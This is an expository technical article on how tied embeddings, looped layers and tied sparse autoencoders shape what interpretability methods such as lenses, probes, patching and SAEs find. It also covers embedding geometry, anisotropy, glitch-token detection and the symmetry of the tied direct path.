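# How Weight Sharing and Tied Embeddings Shape What Interpretability Methods Find

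## Where weights are shared, and what interpretability methods read

Weight sharing means using one set of learned parameters in two or more places in a neural network. Language models often use the same matrix to turn input words into vectors and to turn vectors into scores for possible next words. Some models run the same group of layers several times. Interpretability researchers study a trained network's internal numbers to work out what information they carry and how the network arrives at its output. The sparse autoencoder, one of their main tools, can also share weights. Each of these choices can affect what researchers find.

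### One token's path through a transformer

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, as a running sum. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of V entries. For "in", the last token of the text "Rome is in", the model looks up the matching row of the input embedding W_E, a V by d matrix that holds one vector of d numbers per token. That row is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a vector that every layer adds its output to.

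A layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions (here, something about "Rome"), and the feedforward block transforms the vector at its own position. Both add their results to the stream, so that after L layers

x_L = x_0 + (all attention outputs) + (all feedforward outputs)

A final normalization then rescales x_L. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift; many recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. Last comes the unembedding W_U, a d by V matrix that turns the state into one score, or logit, per token:

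logits = Norm(x_L) W_U

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, and "Italy" should come out near the top.

Since x_L is a sum and W_U is linear, a researcher can calculate how much each component adds to a logit if the normalization's rescaling factor is treated as a constant. The simplest contribution, the direct path, passes through no layers. For the whole vocabulary, it is the V by V matrix W_E W_U, whose entry in row i and column j is the amount that token i's embedding alone adds to the logit of token j.

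### Three places to share weights

Tied embeddings use one matrix at both ends of the model:

W_U = W_E^T

The superscript T stands for the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. With tied embeddings, the model uses the same vector to represent "Italy" as an input and to score "Italy" as the next token, so the direct path becomes the symmetric matrix W_E W_E^T. An untied model learns separate input and output matrices.

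A looped transformer applies one block of layers, F, several times in a row. With R loops,

h_(r+1) = F(h_r), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

The weights inside F stay fixed while the state h changes from loop to loop. A block of two layers looped eight times stores the weights of two layers but executes a layer sixteen times, so it has sixteen virtual layers. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, distinguishes strict sharing, where every loop uses exactly the same weights, from relaxed sharing, where each loop also has some parameters of its own, such as a small correction to the shared matrices. The Universal Transformer (2019) can repeat a single layer, while Huginn (2025) repeats a block of four and keeps ordinary layers before and after it.

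A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on a finished model's activations, the internal vectors that the model computes on a given text. Its encoder matrix detects things in the activation and its decoder matrix rebuilds the activation from what the encoder found. In a tied SAE,

W_enc = W_dec^T

Tying the embeddings or looping the layers constrains the model under study, so if a probe then gives a different result, the model may have learned something different. Tying an SAE's weights doesn't change the model. If a tied and an untied SAE trained on the same activations produce different features, the difference comes from what each SAE can express or from random variation between training runs.

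### The methods

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the state h_ℓ after some middle layer ℓ and decodes it as though it were the final one:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

The output is the prediction that the model would make if it skipped all later layers. This works only as far as middle layers represent things in the same coordinates as the last layer, and in some models they do not. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It learns an affine map (a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ) for each layer:

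TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(h_ℓ A_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts the map to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final output. This divergence is zero when the two probability distributions agree. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) points out that the divergence remaining after training indicates how compatible a layer's states are with the output. Both lenses use the model's own W_U, so tying the embeddings changes the lenses as well as the model they measure.

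A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict some property of the input. To look for sentiment, a researcher collects activations from positive and negative sentences and fits the flat boundary that best separates them. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is a candidate for the model's sentiment direction. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and a strong enough probe may learn the task by itself. One check is to train the same probe on randomized labels and measure its accuracy. Ferrando and colleagues observe that the unembedding is also a kind of probe, with the vocabulary's tokens as its classes.

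Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in", saves one activation, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes "Rome is in". If the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France", that activation carried information the model uses to predict the country. A component's effect is the difference between the normal output and the output after the replacement. Ablation is a cruder method that replaces the activation with zeros, an average over many inputs, or a noisy version of the original. Zeros and noise can push a model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text. Later layers also sometimes compensate for the ablation, which makes the component look less important than it is.

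Sparse autoencoders are meant to address superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the model represents. For example, three arrows of equal length, spreading from one point at 120 degrees to each other, can stand for three features in two dimensions. They cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, measuring the state against each arrow gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are present, each with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the same step picks out the right features but at half their strength. This interference does little harm when features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in experiments on toy models that superposition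 appears when features are sparse in this sense.

An SAE tries to undo the packing by giving each feature a unit of its own. For an activation z of d numbers it computes m latents, with m larger than d, and then a reconstruction ẑ:

a = ReLU((z − b_dec) W_enc + b_enc)

ẑ = a W_dec + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training minimizes

‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖a‖₁

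where the first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second, the sum of the latents' sizes times a constant α, pushes most of them to zero. Each latent has an encoder direction (its column of W_enc), which detects, and a decoder direction (its row of W_dec), which it adds to the reconstruction when active. A latent may match a feature of the model or may not. Researchers usually judge an SAE by how many latents are active on an average input and by how well the language model still predicts text when ẑ replaces z. Neither number settles whether the latents are the model's own features.

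### Why designers tie embeddings, and who does it now

Mnih and Hinton used one matrix for both the input and output embeddings in a 2009 language model, without explaining or testing the choice. Two groups working at the same time later made the case for tying. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, tied the embeddings of LSTMs, the recurrent networks then in common use. On the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, their large model shrank from 66 to 51 million parameters, and its test perplexity fell from 78.4 to 74.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a prediction leaves open, so lower is better. Perplexity on the training text rose from 37.8 to 48.5, which shows that the smaller model was overfitting less.

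Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, supplied a theoretical argument. They added a term to the training loss that rewards the model for giving some probability to words whose vectors resemble the correct word's vector u. In an idealized case, with only this extra term, very soft probabilities and no loss left at the end of training, the logits must satisfy

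h W_U = u W_E^T

for every training example, where h is the final state. Given enough varied examples, it follows that W_U = A W_E^T for some d by d matrix A. The network can apply A itself before the output layer, so setting W_U = W_E^T costs nothing. In a small LSTM that they trained with the extra term, the distance between the subspaces of the two matrices fell from almost 1, the value for unrelated subspaces, to about 0.06. For interpretability the fate of A is the interesting part. It does not vanish but moves into the layers, which is where lenses and probes look.

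The lasting practical reason to tie embeddings is that it saves parameters. An embedding matrix has V times d entries however few layers the model has, so it makes up a larger share of small models. Lopardo and colleagues report this share for Pythia, a suite of untied models that the research group EleutherAI released for studying training. The two embedding matrices hold 73.4% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter model, 25.1% at 410 million and 9.2% at 2.8 billion. Tying would remove half of these embedding parameters. Vocabularies have grown since, so the share falls more slowly as models get larger. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens and, for the 12-billion-parameter model, about 1 billion embedding parameters beside 10.9 billion others. Each trainable parameter also takes up extra memory during training, and *Kronecker Embeddings*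 (Shravan, 2026) puts the optimizer's overhead at about 16 bytes per parameter.

Whether tying also makes a better model depends on the setting. *onóna* (2026), a paper on alternatives to ordinary tying, reports that at 142 million parameters an untied model ended with a slightly higher loss than the tied one, by 0.009 nats, despite its extra parameters. But Chung and colleagues found in 2020 that separate matrices improved average scores on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark.

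Current practice follows the arithmetic fairly closely. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, surveyed 291 repositories of downloadable models in October 2026 and counted 101 tied and 190 untied. These are counts of repositories, including fine-tuned copies, so they say little about how many people use each kind. The main families in the survey divide like this:

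| Family | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B and larger |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | 1B to 9B | none in the survey |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 8B |
| SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 | 135M to 3B | none in the survey |
| OLMo 2 and 3 | none | 1B, 7B |
| gpt-oss | none | 20B, 120B |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K2 | none | all |

Newer releases follow the pattern. The survey lists a fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B as tied. Qwen describes the output layer of Qwen3.5 4B as tied to the token embedding. With 248,320 tokens and a width of 2,560, a second matrix would add about 636 million parameters to a 4-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives untied embeddings as the default for the same generation, in a configuration modelled on the 27B version. Size isn't the only factor, though, since OLMo 2 1B and MiniCPM5 1B are untied, while IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and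 Tencent's Hunyuan 7B are tied.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Evidence that weight sharing affects the results of these methods should show a change in a consistent direction when other differences are held fixed. If a gap appears in one pair of models and reverses in the next, it probably comes from differences between training runs rather than from sharing, because even models with the same architecture differ internally when trained from different random initializations.

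The table shows why this is hard to answer with existing models. Qwen3 4B is tied and Qwen3 8B is untied, but they also differ in size. The original OLMo comes closer, with a tied 1B model from February 2024 and an untied one from July that have the same core architecture. However, the developers trained them on different versions of their dataset. A clean comparison needs two models trained alike except that only one shares the weights in question.

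It isn't obvious which ordinary model a looped model should be compared with. One with the same number of parameters does less computation, and one with the same number of layer executions has more parameters. Le and colleagues describe a comparison of the second kind, in which Saunshi and colleagues trained a 12-layer block run twice and an ordinary 24-layer model on 250 billion tokens each. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but had worse perplexity (7.90 against 7.40), so even in a sensible comparison, which model did better depended on the measure. Tied and untied SAEs are easier to compare because a researcher can train both on the same activations, several times if necessary, with a small fraction of the compute needed to train a language model.

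## How tying changes the token embeddings

A tied matrix both embeds input tokens and scores possible output tokens, and each use produces its own gradient during training. These gradients differ in how many token embeddings they update and how many layers they pass through, so the shared matrix won't necessarily end up halfway between the input and output matrices an untied model would learn.

### Two gradients for one matrix

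Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, which is opposite to the gradient. Suppose the model has processed some text and arrived at a final, normalized state h. Write e_i for the row of the shared matrix that belongs to token i. The logit of token i is h · e_i. If the next token is in fact t, the loss is

L = −log p_t = −h · e_t + log Σ_j exp(h · e_j)

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to t. Differentiating with respect to e_i in its role as an output vector gives

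∂L/∂e_i (output) = (p_i − y_i) h

with y_i equal to 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A plain gradient step pulls the correct token's vector towards h and pushes every other vector away from h, in proportion to the probability that the model wrongly gave it. The softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so every row of the vocabulary gets a push at every step.

On the input side, e_i matters only where token i occurs in the text. If x_0(s) is the vector that enters the residual stream at position s, then

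∂L/∂e_i (input) = Σ ∂L/∂x_0(s), summed over the positions s where token i occurs

A token that is absent from the batch, the set of texts in one training step, gets nothing. For the tokens that are present, the signal comes back through the whole network. Treating the states at all positions as one long vector,

∂L/∂x_0 = ∂L/∂x_L (I + J_L) … (I + J_1)

Here J_ℓ holds the derivatives of what layer ℓ adds to the stream, and the identity matrix I appears because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it. An untied model uses the output gradient to update W_U and the input gradient to update W_E, while a tied model uses their sum to update the one shared matrix.

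Press and Wolf had already concluded from the update rules of recurrent networks that a tied matrix evolves more like an untied output embedding than an untied input embedding. *Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation* (2020) gives the usual explanation for why tying helped, which is that without it, few input vectors change at each step and the gradient has to travel a long way back through the network to reach them.

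Tying can also make a model start training by predicting that the current token will repeat. Many designs initialize the layers so that they add almost nothing at first, which leaves the final state as the input token's own vector, rescaled. A tied model then scores that vector against itself. *Revisiting Shared Embeddings at the Output of Language Models*, a post on the Chinese blog kexue.fm, derives a starting loss of about log(e^(dσ) + V − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. For d = 1,024 and σ = 1/√d this comes to 32, whereas a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. The output gradient first has to undo this self-prediction. The blogger tried several remedies, including smaller initial weights and an extra projection before the output. Training converged most slowly with smaller weights, but all the remedies ended with about the same performance.

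### Which untied matrix the shared one resembles

Lopardo and colleagues tested whether the output role shapes tied embeddings in transformers more than the input role does. Besides the OLMo-1B and Qwen3 models from the previous section, they compared GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, with Pythia-2.8B, which is untied. Both were trained on the Pile, a public text dataset, and they share a codebase.

The coordinates of a residual stream are arbitrary, so vectors from two separately trained models are not directly comparable. Lopardo and colleagues compared the two matrices by averaging the cosine similarity over tokens (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). They did this first with no map between the matrices, then after fitting a rotation, which preserves all distances and angles, and finally after fitting an unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch the space.

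| Comparison | No map | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B: untied output and tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo-1B: untied input and tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| OLMo-1B: untied input and untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| GPT-Neo/Pythia: untied output and tied | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| GPT-Neo/Pythia: untied input and tied | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |
| GPT-Neo/Pythia: untied input and untied output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |

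In both pairs the tied matrix is closer to the untied output matrix. Fitting a map creates some agreement even between unrelated matrices, so two random matrices of OLMo-1B's size would score about 0.17 after the best rotation and 0.20 after the best linear map. All the fitted values in the table are well above these chance levels.

The "no map" column means little between models, but it is meaningful for the untied model's input and output matrices because both use the same residual stream. A similarity of 0.012 means that, on average, the vector that represents a token such as "Italy" as an input is almost perpendicular to the vector that scores the same token as a prediction. Tying forces these two vectors to be identical, which is a large change in geometry.

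The Qwen3 models have different widths, so this comparison measured how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours in one matrix are also among its ten nearest in the other. The tied Qwen3 4B matrix shares 71.0% of these neighbours with Qwen3 8B's output matrix and 36.6% with its input matrix. For OLMo the figures are 73.3% and 49.6%. For GPT-Neo and Pythia they are much closer, at 40.8% and 37.2%. Pythia's own input and output matrices share 61.1% with each other, so in this pair a token's neighbours depend more on which model the matrix comes from than on whether it is an input or output matrix.

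The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset, which would tend to lower both the input and output similarities. Since both comparisons involve the same two models, this doesn't obviously explain why one similarity is lower than the other. A more serious worry is that untied input matrices change less during training. In the untied OLMo-1B, the output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.56 with their random starting values by step 20,000, while the input vectors were still at 0.87. In OLMo-7B, the figures at step 50,000 were 0.38 and 0.75. A matrix that keeps much of its random start will resemble any other matrix less. Comparing the input matrices of two untied runs would show how much of the gap comes from this.

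Vector lengths can be compared without a fitted map. After 10,000 training steps, nearly all the input vectors in the untied OLMo-1B had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0, regardless of how common the token was. In the untied output matrix, length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell. The tied matrix showed the same pattern. Together with the neighbour counts, this is good evidence that tied embeddings are mostly output embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues also found that early layers were harder to decode in tied models, a result the next section discusses along with the lenses.

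### How much the gradient experiment proves

Lopardo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the relative size of the two gradients. They trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded both gradients at every step. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output gradient made up about 70% of the total norm and the input gradient about 30%. They then multiplied the input gradient by a constant before adding it to the output gradient, and compared the resulting matrix with the untied model at the same step.

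| Step | Input gradient multiplied by | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.172 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.173 | 0.197 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.173 | 0.190 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

The changes are all consistent with the prediction, and an intervention is the right design because it can show causation, which a comparison of finished models can't. But the changes are tiny and each row is a single training run, so we can't tell whether a change of 0.006 exceeds the ordinary variation between runs. The drop of 0.015 in similarity to the output matrix looks more solid, though it has the same problem.

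The values at step 1,000 are even less informative than they seem. Two random matrices of this size would have a similarity of 0.172 after a rotation. The untied input matrix was still close to its random starting values at that point, so it had little learned structure for the tied matrix to resemble. For the same reason, a larger real effect on the input side would also have been hard to detect.

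If the gradients otherwise kept their sizes, multiplying the input gradient by five would change the ratio of input to output gradient from 30:70 to 150:70. Yet the tied matrix still resembled the output matrix far more than the input matrix, and the gap between the two similarities shrank only from 0.168 to 0.147, or by about an eighth. Gradient size may contribute to the bias, but on this evidence it isn't the main cause.

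The number of tokens that each gradient reaches probably doesn't explain why the output gradient can have more influence on the embeddings even when it is smaller. Each step covered about 2 million tokens of text, enough to include most of the vocabulary. A better candidate is how consistent each gradient's direction is. The norm measures a gradient at one step, and gradients that keep changing direction cancel out over many steps. If the output gradient for a token points the same way more often, it will change the embedding more over training, even when its norm is smaller. Nobody has tested this in these runs.

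The intervention did not improve the model overall either. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard test text, rose from 35.71 to 36.64. Accuracy rose on some benchmarks, such as OpenBookQA (0.256 to 0.278), and fell on others, such as BoolQ (0.576 to 0.548).

### Two kinds of similarity in one matrix

Even with perfectly balanced gradients, the two roles might want different geometry. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, make this precise with two definitions. Two tokens u and v are semantically equivalent if swapping one for the other in a text never changes the probabilities of the other words:

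p(y | context, u) = p(y | context, v) for every context and every y

They are conditionally equivalent if they are always equally likely to fill a gap:

p(u | context) = p(v | context) for every context

The distributional hypothesis from linguistics holds that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The strong form used here says that two tokens are semantically equivalent exactly when they are conditionally equivalent. This can fail for pairs like "while" and "whilst". They are nearly equivalent semantically, since swapping them hardly affects the rest of a sentence, but they are not conditionally equivalent, because "while" is much more likely to appear.

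If tokens u and v are conditionally equivalent, a perfect model must give them equal logits in every context, so their output vectors e_u and e_v must satisfy h · (e_u − e_v) = 0 for every final state h. If the final states include d linearly independent vectors, the only solution is e_u = e_v.

The matching claim for input vectors is that semantically equivalent tokens should lie close together. Bertolotti and Cazzola offer a theorem for a model with one simplified attention layer, which bounds the distance between the two vectors by

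2 min_context max(‖X_u‖, ‖X_v‖)

where X_u is the matrix of all input vectors in a text containing u. This bound doesn't do the job. X_u includes the vector of u itself, so its norm is at least as large as that vector's length, and the triangle inequality gives the same bound for any two tokens at all. The input half of the argument therefore rests on intuition (giving both tokens the same vector is the easiest way to treat them alike) and on experiments.

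The experiments used short binary strings followed by a symbol for whether the sum was even or odd, with one digit hidden for the model to fill in. Each digit had two interchangeable symbols. The two symbols for 1 were equally common, so they were both semantically and conditionally equivalent. One symbol for 0 appeared nine times as often as the other, so these two were only semantically equivalent. In a one-layer untied model with four-dimensional vectors, both pairs converged in the input matrix, while only the symbols for 1 converged in the output matrix. In the tied model, the symbols for 1 converged faster, but training pushed the symbols for 0 both together and apart, and they did not converge. The untied model was slightly more accurate over five runs.

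With two layers and vectors of 32 numbers, the untied model was no longer more accurate than the tied one, though the symbols for 0 still came together only in the untied model's input matrix. In a wider model, two vectors can agree in most directions and differ in one that encodes frequency, so the contradiction probably reduces accuracy only slightly in language models with thousands of dimensions. It still affects nearest-neighbour lookups. A neighbour in an untied input matrix is a token with similar effects on the prediction, while in a tied matrix it may instead be a token that is likely to appear in the same contexts.

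Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of probe words in the input embeddings of three tied models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM2 135M) and three untied ones (Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b). Typographic variants dominated in all six. In DeepSeek-V3, the top five neighbours of "run" were all versions of the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation, ahead of "running", "runner" and "ran". Finding such clusters in a tied model is therefore not evidence that tying caused them. The result also limits the argument about contradictory pressures, because "Run" and "run" are still neighbours in tied models even though they mean the same thing but fit different places in a sentence.

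### Does tying crowd the vectors into a cone?

Token vectors often crowd into a narrow cone. Researchers call this anisotropy, and they call an even spread across all directions isotropy. In an anisotropic matrix, unrelated tokens have high cosine similarity, which makes similarity a poor guide to meaning. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) lists tying among several proposed causes of anisotropy, along with the gradients of rare tokens and self-attention.

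The first evidence against tying came from Pythia. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models have isotropic embeddings and adjust their final layer normalization in a way that favours isotropy. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Machina and Mercer attribute the difference from similar models to the absence of tying. But Pythia differs from other model families in other ways too.

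Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk themselves point to Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. Their starting point is a 2021 finding by Biś and colleagues that the cone is mostly a shift: the average token vector moves away from the origin, and subtracting it leaves the vectors almost isotropic. So the question becomes what moves the average. The output gradients of all tokens add up to

Σ_i (p_i − y_i) h = (1 − 1) h = 0

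because the probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one token is correct. With plain gradient descent, which multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, output gradients therefore cannot move the average at all. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, their vectors move by multiples of +0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h, which cancel.

Adam breaks the balance because it divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so for a gradient of the same size, a token that is 100 times rarer gets an update about ten times as large. If Adam triples the third token's update in the example, the updates sum to −0.2h, and the mean embedding moves. Rare tokens are seldom the correct next token, so most of their enlarged updates point away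 from h.

To test this they built Coupled Adam, which uses one shared average for all token vectors, and trained tied models with both versions. They measured isotropy as

min_c Z(c) / max_c Z(c), with Z(c) = Σ_i exp(c · e_i)

where c runs over the principal directions of the matrix. A value of 1 means that no direction stands out.

| Tied model and training tokens | Isotropy, Adam | Isotropy, Coupled Adam | Relative shift, Adam | Relative shift, Coupled Adam |
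|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 20 billion | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 760M, 20 billion | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 1.3B, 105 billion | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2.6B, 210 billion | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

The relative shift is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. Results for the two smaller models are averages over three runs with small variation, and those for the two larger models come from single runs. This experiment is much stronger evidence than a comparison of Pythia with other families, since only the optimizer's treatment of the embeddings changed. Tied models can have nearly isotropic embeddings, so tying alone doesn't produce the cone.

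Some shift remains in the largest models. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying causes it, but they did not test this. Their explanation would make sense, because a tied matrix also receives input gradients, which need not sum to zero.

Tying doesn't seem to be necessary for a cone either. Of the six models Shravan measured, the untied gpt-oss-120b had the most anisotropic input embeddings, with about 60 times the anisotropy of the next model. Ordinary training settings also change the geometry. For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with up to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. Larger batches and stronger weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each step, both raised the effective rank of the unembedding. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix uses its dimensions.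 If tied and untied models also differ in these settings, a difference in their geometry could therefore come from the settings rather than from tying.

*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared methods for stabilizing training, some of which remove the shift by centring the output vectors on zero, and found that they ranked in the same order with and without tying. Bernas and colleagues tracked token vectors across training checkpoints and found that frequent tokens moved less in both the untied Pythia models and the tied SmolLM2 models, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the average position.

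Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue that anisotropy comes with the architecture, but they find it in the hidden states of models trained on text and other kinds of data. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the geometry of the unembedding is a poor guide to the geometry of the final hidden states, so finding a cone in either one is not evidence that the other has one.

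Tying affects where the shift can do harm. Adam shifts the output vectors. In an untied model, this shift need not reach the input matrix, but a tied model uses the same matrix for both, so every token adds the same offset to the residual stream. Subtracting the average vector before measuring cosine similarity, as Shravan did for all six models, is an easy precaution in either case.

### Finding tokens that the model never learned

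The difference between the two gradients is useful for finding glitch tokens. Developers often build a tokenizer from different text than they train the model on, so some tokens rarely or never appear in training. Putting one into a prompt can produce garbled output. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", from the GPT-2 tokenizer. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed automatic methods for finding such tokens from a model's weights, and they had to use a different method for tied models.

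In an untied model, a token that never appears in training gets no input gradient. Its input vector stays at its starting value, which is usually small, unless weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Land and Bartolo therefore rank tokens by the length of their input vectors and check the shortest.

In a tied model the same vector also gets an output gradient at every step. The token is never the correct answer, so the gradient always pushes its vector away from the current state h. All unused tokens get nearly the same pushes and end up pointing in a similar direction. Length is then unreliable. Under standard Adam, rarer tokens even tended to have longer vectors in the tied models of Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk. Land and Bartolo instead average the vectors of some tokens that they know to be unused, and rank every token i by its cosine distance from that average u_ref:

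1 − (e_i · u_ref) / (‖e_i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

The tied method needs those known examples to start from, which can be placeholder tokens or bytes that never occur in valid text. The untied method needs no examples. It also avoids flagging control tokens that the model has learned to read but never to predict because they appear only in inputs, such as a start-of-text marker.

Land and Bartolo then prompted each model to repeat the top 2% of candidates and counted a token as confirmed if its probability never reached 1%. They confirmed 3,161 of 5,117 candidates in the tied Gemma 2B and 2,450 of 2,966 in the untied Qwen1.5 32B, but only 14 of 993 in the untied Pythia 6.7B, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same text. They also tested the whole vocabulary of the untied OLMo 7B and confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of them in the top 2%.

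## Reading predictions from tied and untied weights

Researchers can read a model's predictions from its weights, by multiplying the embedding and unembedding matrices, or from its hidden states, by applying a lens. Both methods use the unembedding matrix, so some of what they show in a tied model results from the tying.

### The direct path of a tied model ignores word order

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) explains the direct path using a transformer with no layers. Such a model uses only the current token, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, or how often each token directly follows another. Its logits for the whole vocabulary are W_E W_U, and training moves this matrix towards the bigram log-probabilities. In a larger model, the layers learn some of these statistics and the direct path supplies the rest. The paper gives the example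 that "Obama" often follows "Barack", which no general rule of grammar would predict.

Bigrams depend on order. For example, "Barack" rarely follows "Obama". But with tied embeddings the direct path is W_E W_E^T, and its entry in row i and column j is e_i · e_j, which equals e_j · e_i. The direct path therefore adds the same amount to the logit of "Obama" after "Barack" as to the logit of "Barack" after "Obama".

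The diagonal is also a problem. Each diagonal entry is a squared length, ‖e_i‖², so it can't be negative, and the direct path can never push a token's own logit below zero. Since ‖e_i − e_j‖² is never negative either,

e_i · e_j ≤ (‖e_i‖² + ‖e_j‖²) / 2

The score between any two tokens is therefore no higher than the larger of their scores with themselves.

Suppose a model has three tokens with the vectors (2, 0) for "Barack", (1.5, 1) for "Obama" and (0, 1) for "the". The tied direct path is:

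| Current token | Logit of "Barack" | Logit of "Obama" | Logit of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barack" | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| "Obama" | 3 | 3.25 | 1 |
| "the" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After "Barack", the top prediction is "Barack" again. The softmax gives "Obama" a probability of 27% after "Barack" and "Barack" a probability of 41% after "Obama", so the wrong order gets the higher probability.

An untied model could keep the same input vectors and learn separate output vectors, such as (−1, 0) for "Barack" and (2, −3) for "Obama". After "Barack", the logits would be −2 for "Barack" and 4 for "Obama". After "Obama", they would be −1.5 for "Barack" and 0 for "Obama".

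Real untied models also avoid predicting repeats. The untied OLMo-1B has nearly perpendicular input and output vectors for each token, which puts the diagonal of the direct path near zero, and *Representational Capacity* (2026) finds the same in several other untied models. It also reports that nearly all the models whose token vectors overlap most with each other are tied, and suggests that tying discourages a more orthogonal arrangement. Model size could also explain the overlap, since tied models tend to be small and vectors with fewer dimensions have less room to stay apart.

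The final normalization changes these numbers but restores little of the missing order. For RMSNorm, the logit of token j after token i is

(1/r_i) Σ_k γ_k e_ik e_jk

where r_i is the root mean square of the entries of e_i and γ_k is the learned gain for dimension k. Swapping i and j changes only the divisor. Dividing a row by r_i makes that token's predictions sharper or flatter without reordering them. In the example, with all gains equal to 1, "Obama" after "Barack" scores 2.12 and "Barack" after "Obama" scores 2.35. The gains can change which token comes first, but they affect both orders of a pair equally. Full layer normalization adds a shift, which raises or lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount whatever the input, and subtracts the mean of the entries, which can introduce only a very simple asymmetry (a matrix of rank two at most).

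Ferrando and colleagues explain that researchers can fold the gains into the next matrix to simplify an analysis. The two matrices of a tied model are then usually no longer transposes of each other, so anyone checking whether a model is tied should use the original weights.

### Why circuit analyses add the first MLP to the embedding

If the direct path can't represent order, the layers have to. In the example, a first layer could add (−1, 1) to the vector for "Barack". The state would become (1, 1) and the logits would become 2, 2.5 and 1, giving "Obama" the highest logit. The layer can add a different vector for each token, so the combined result need not be symmetric.

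GPT-2 Small, a tied model, behaves as though its first feedforward block (MLP) does this job. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traces the circuit, or set of cooperating components, that the model uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It measures performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Knocking out the first MLP made this difference negative, so the model preferred the wrong name. Knocking out any other single MLP had little effect, although removing all the later ones together also made the difference negative, at −1.1.

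*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in the same model, gives more direct evidence. It defines a token's "effective embedding" as everything the model computes from that token alone up to and including the first MLP, with attention switched off. To justify including the MLP, the study deleted the original token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP and measured the loss on 3,000 web documents. The loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. This change is too small to show that the raw embedding does harm, but the later layers and the unembedding clearly do not need it. By that point, the first MLP has written its own version of the token into the stream.

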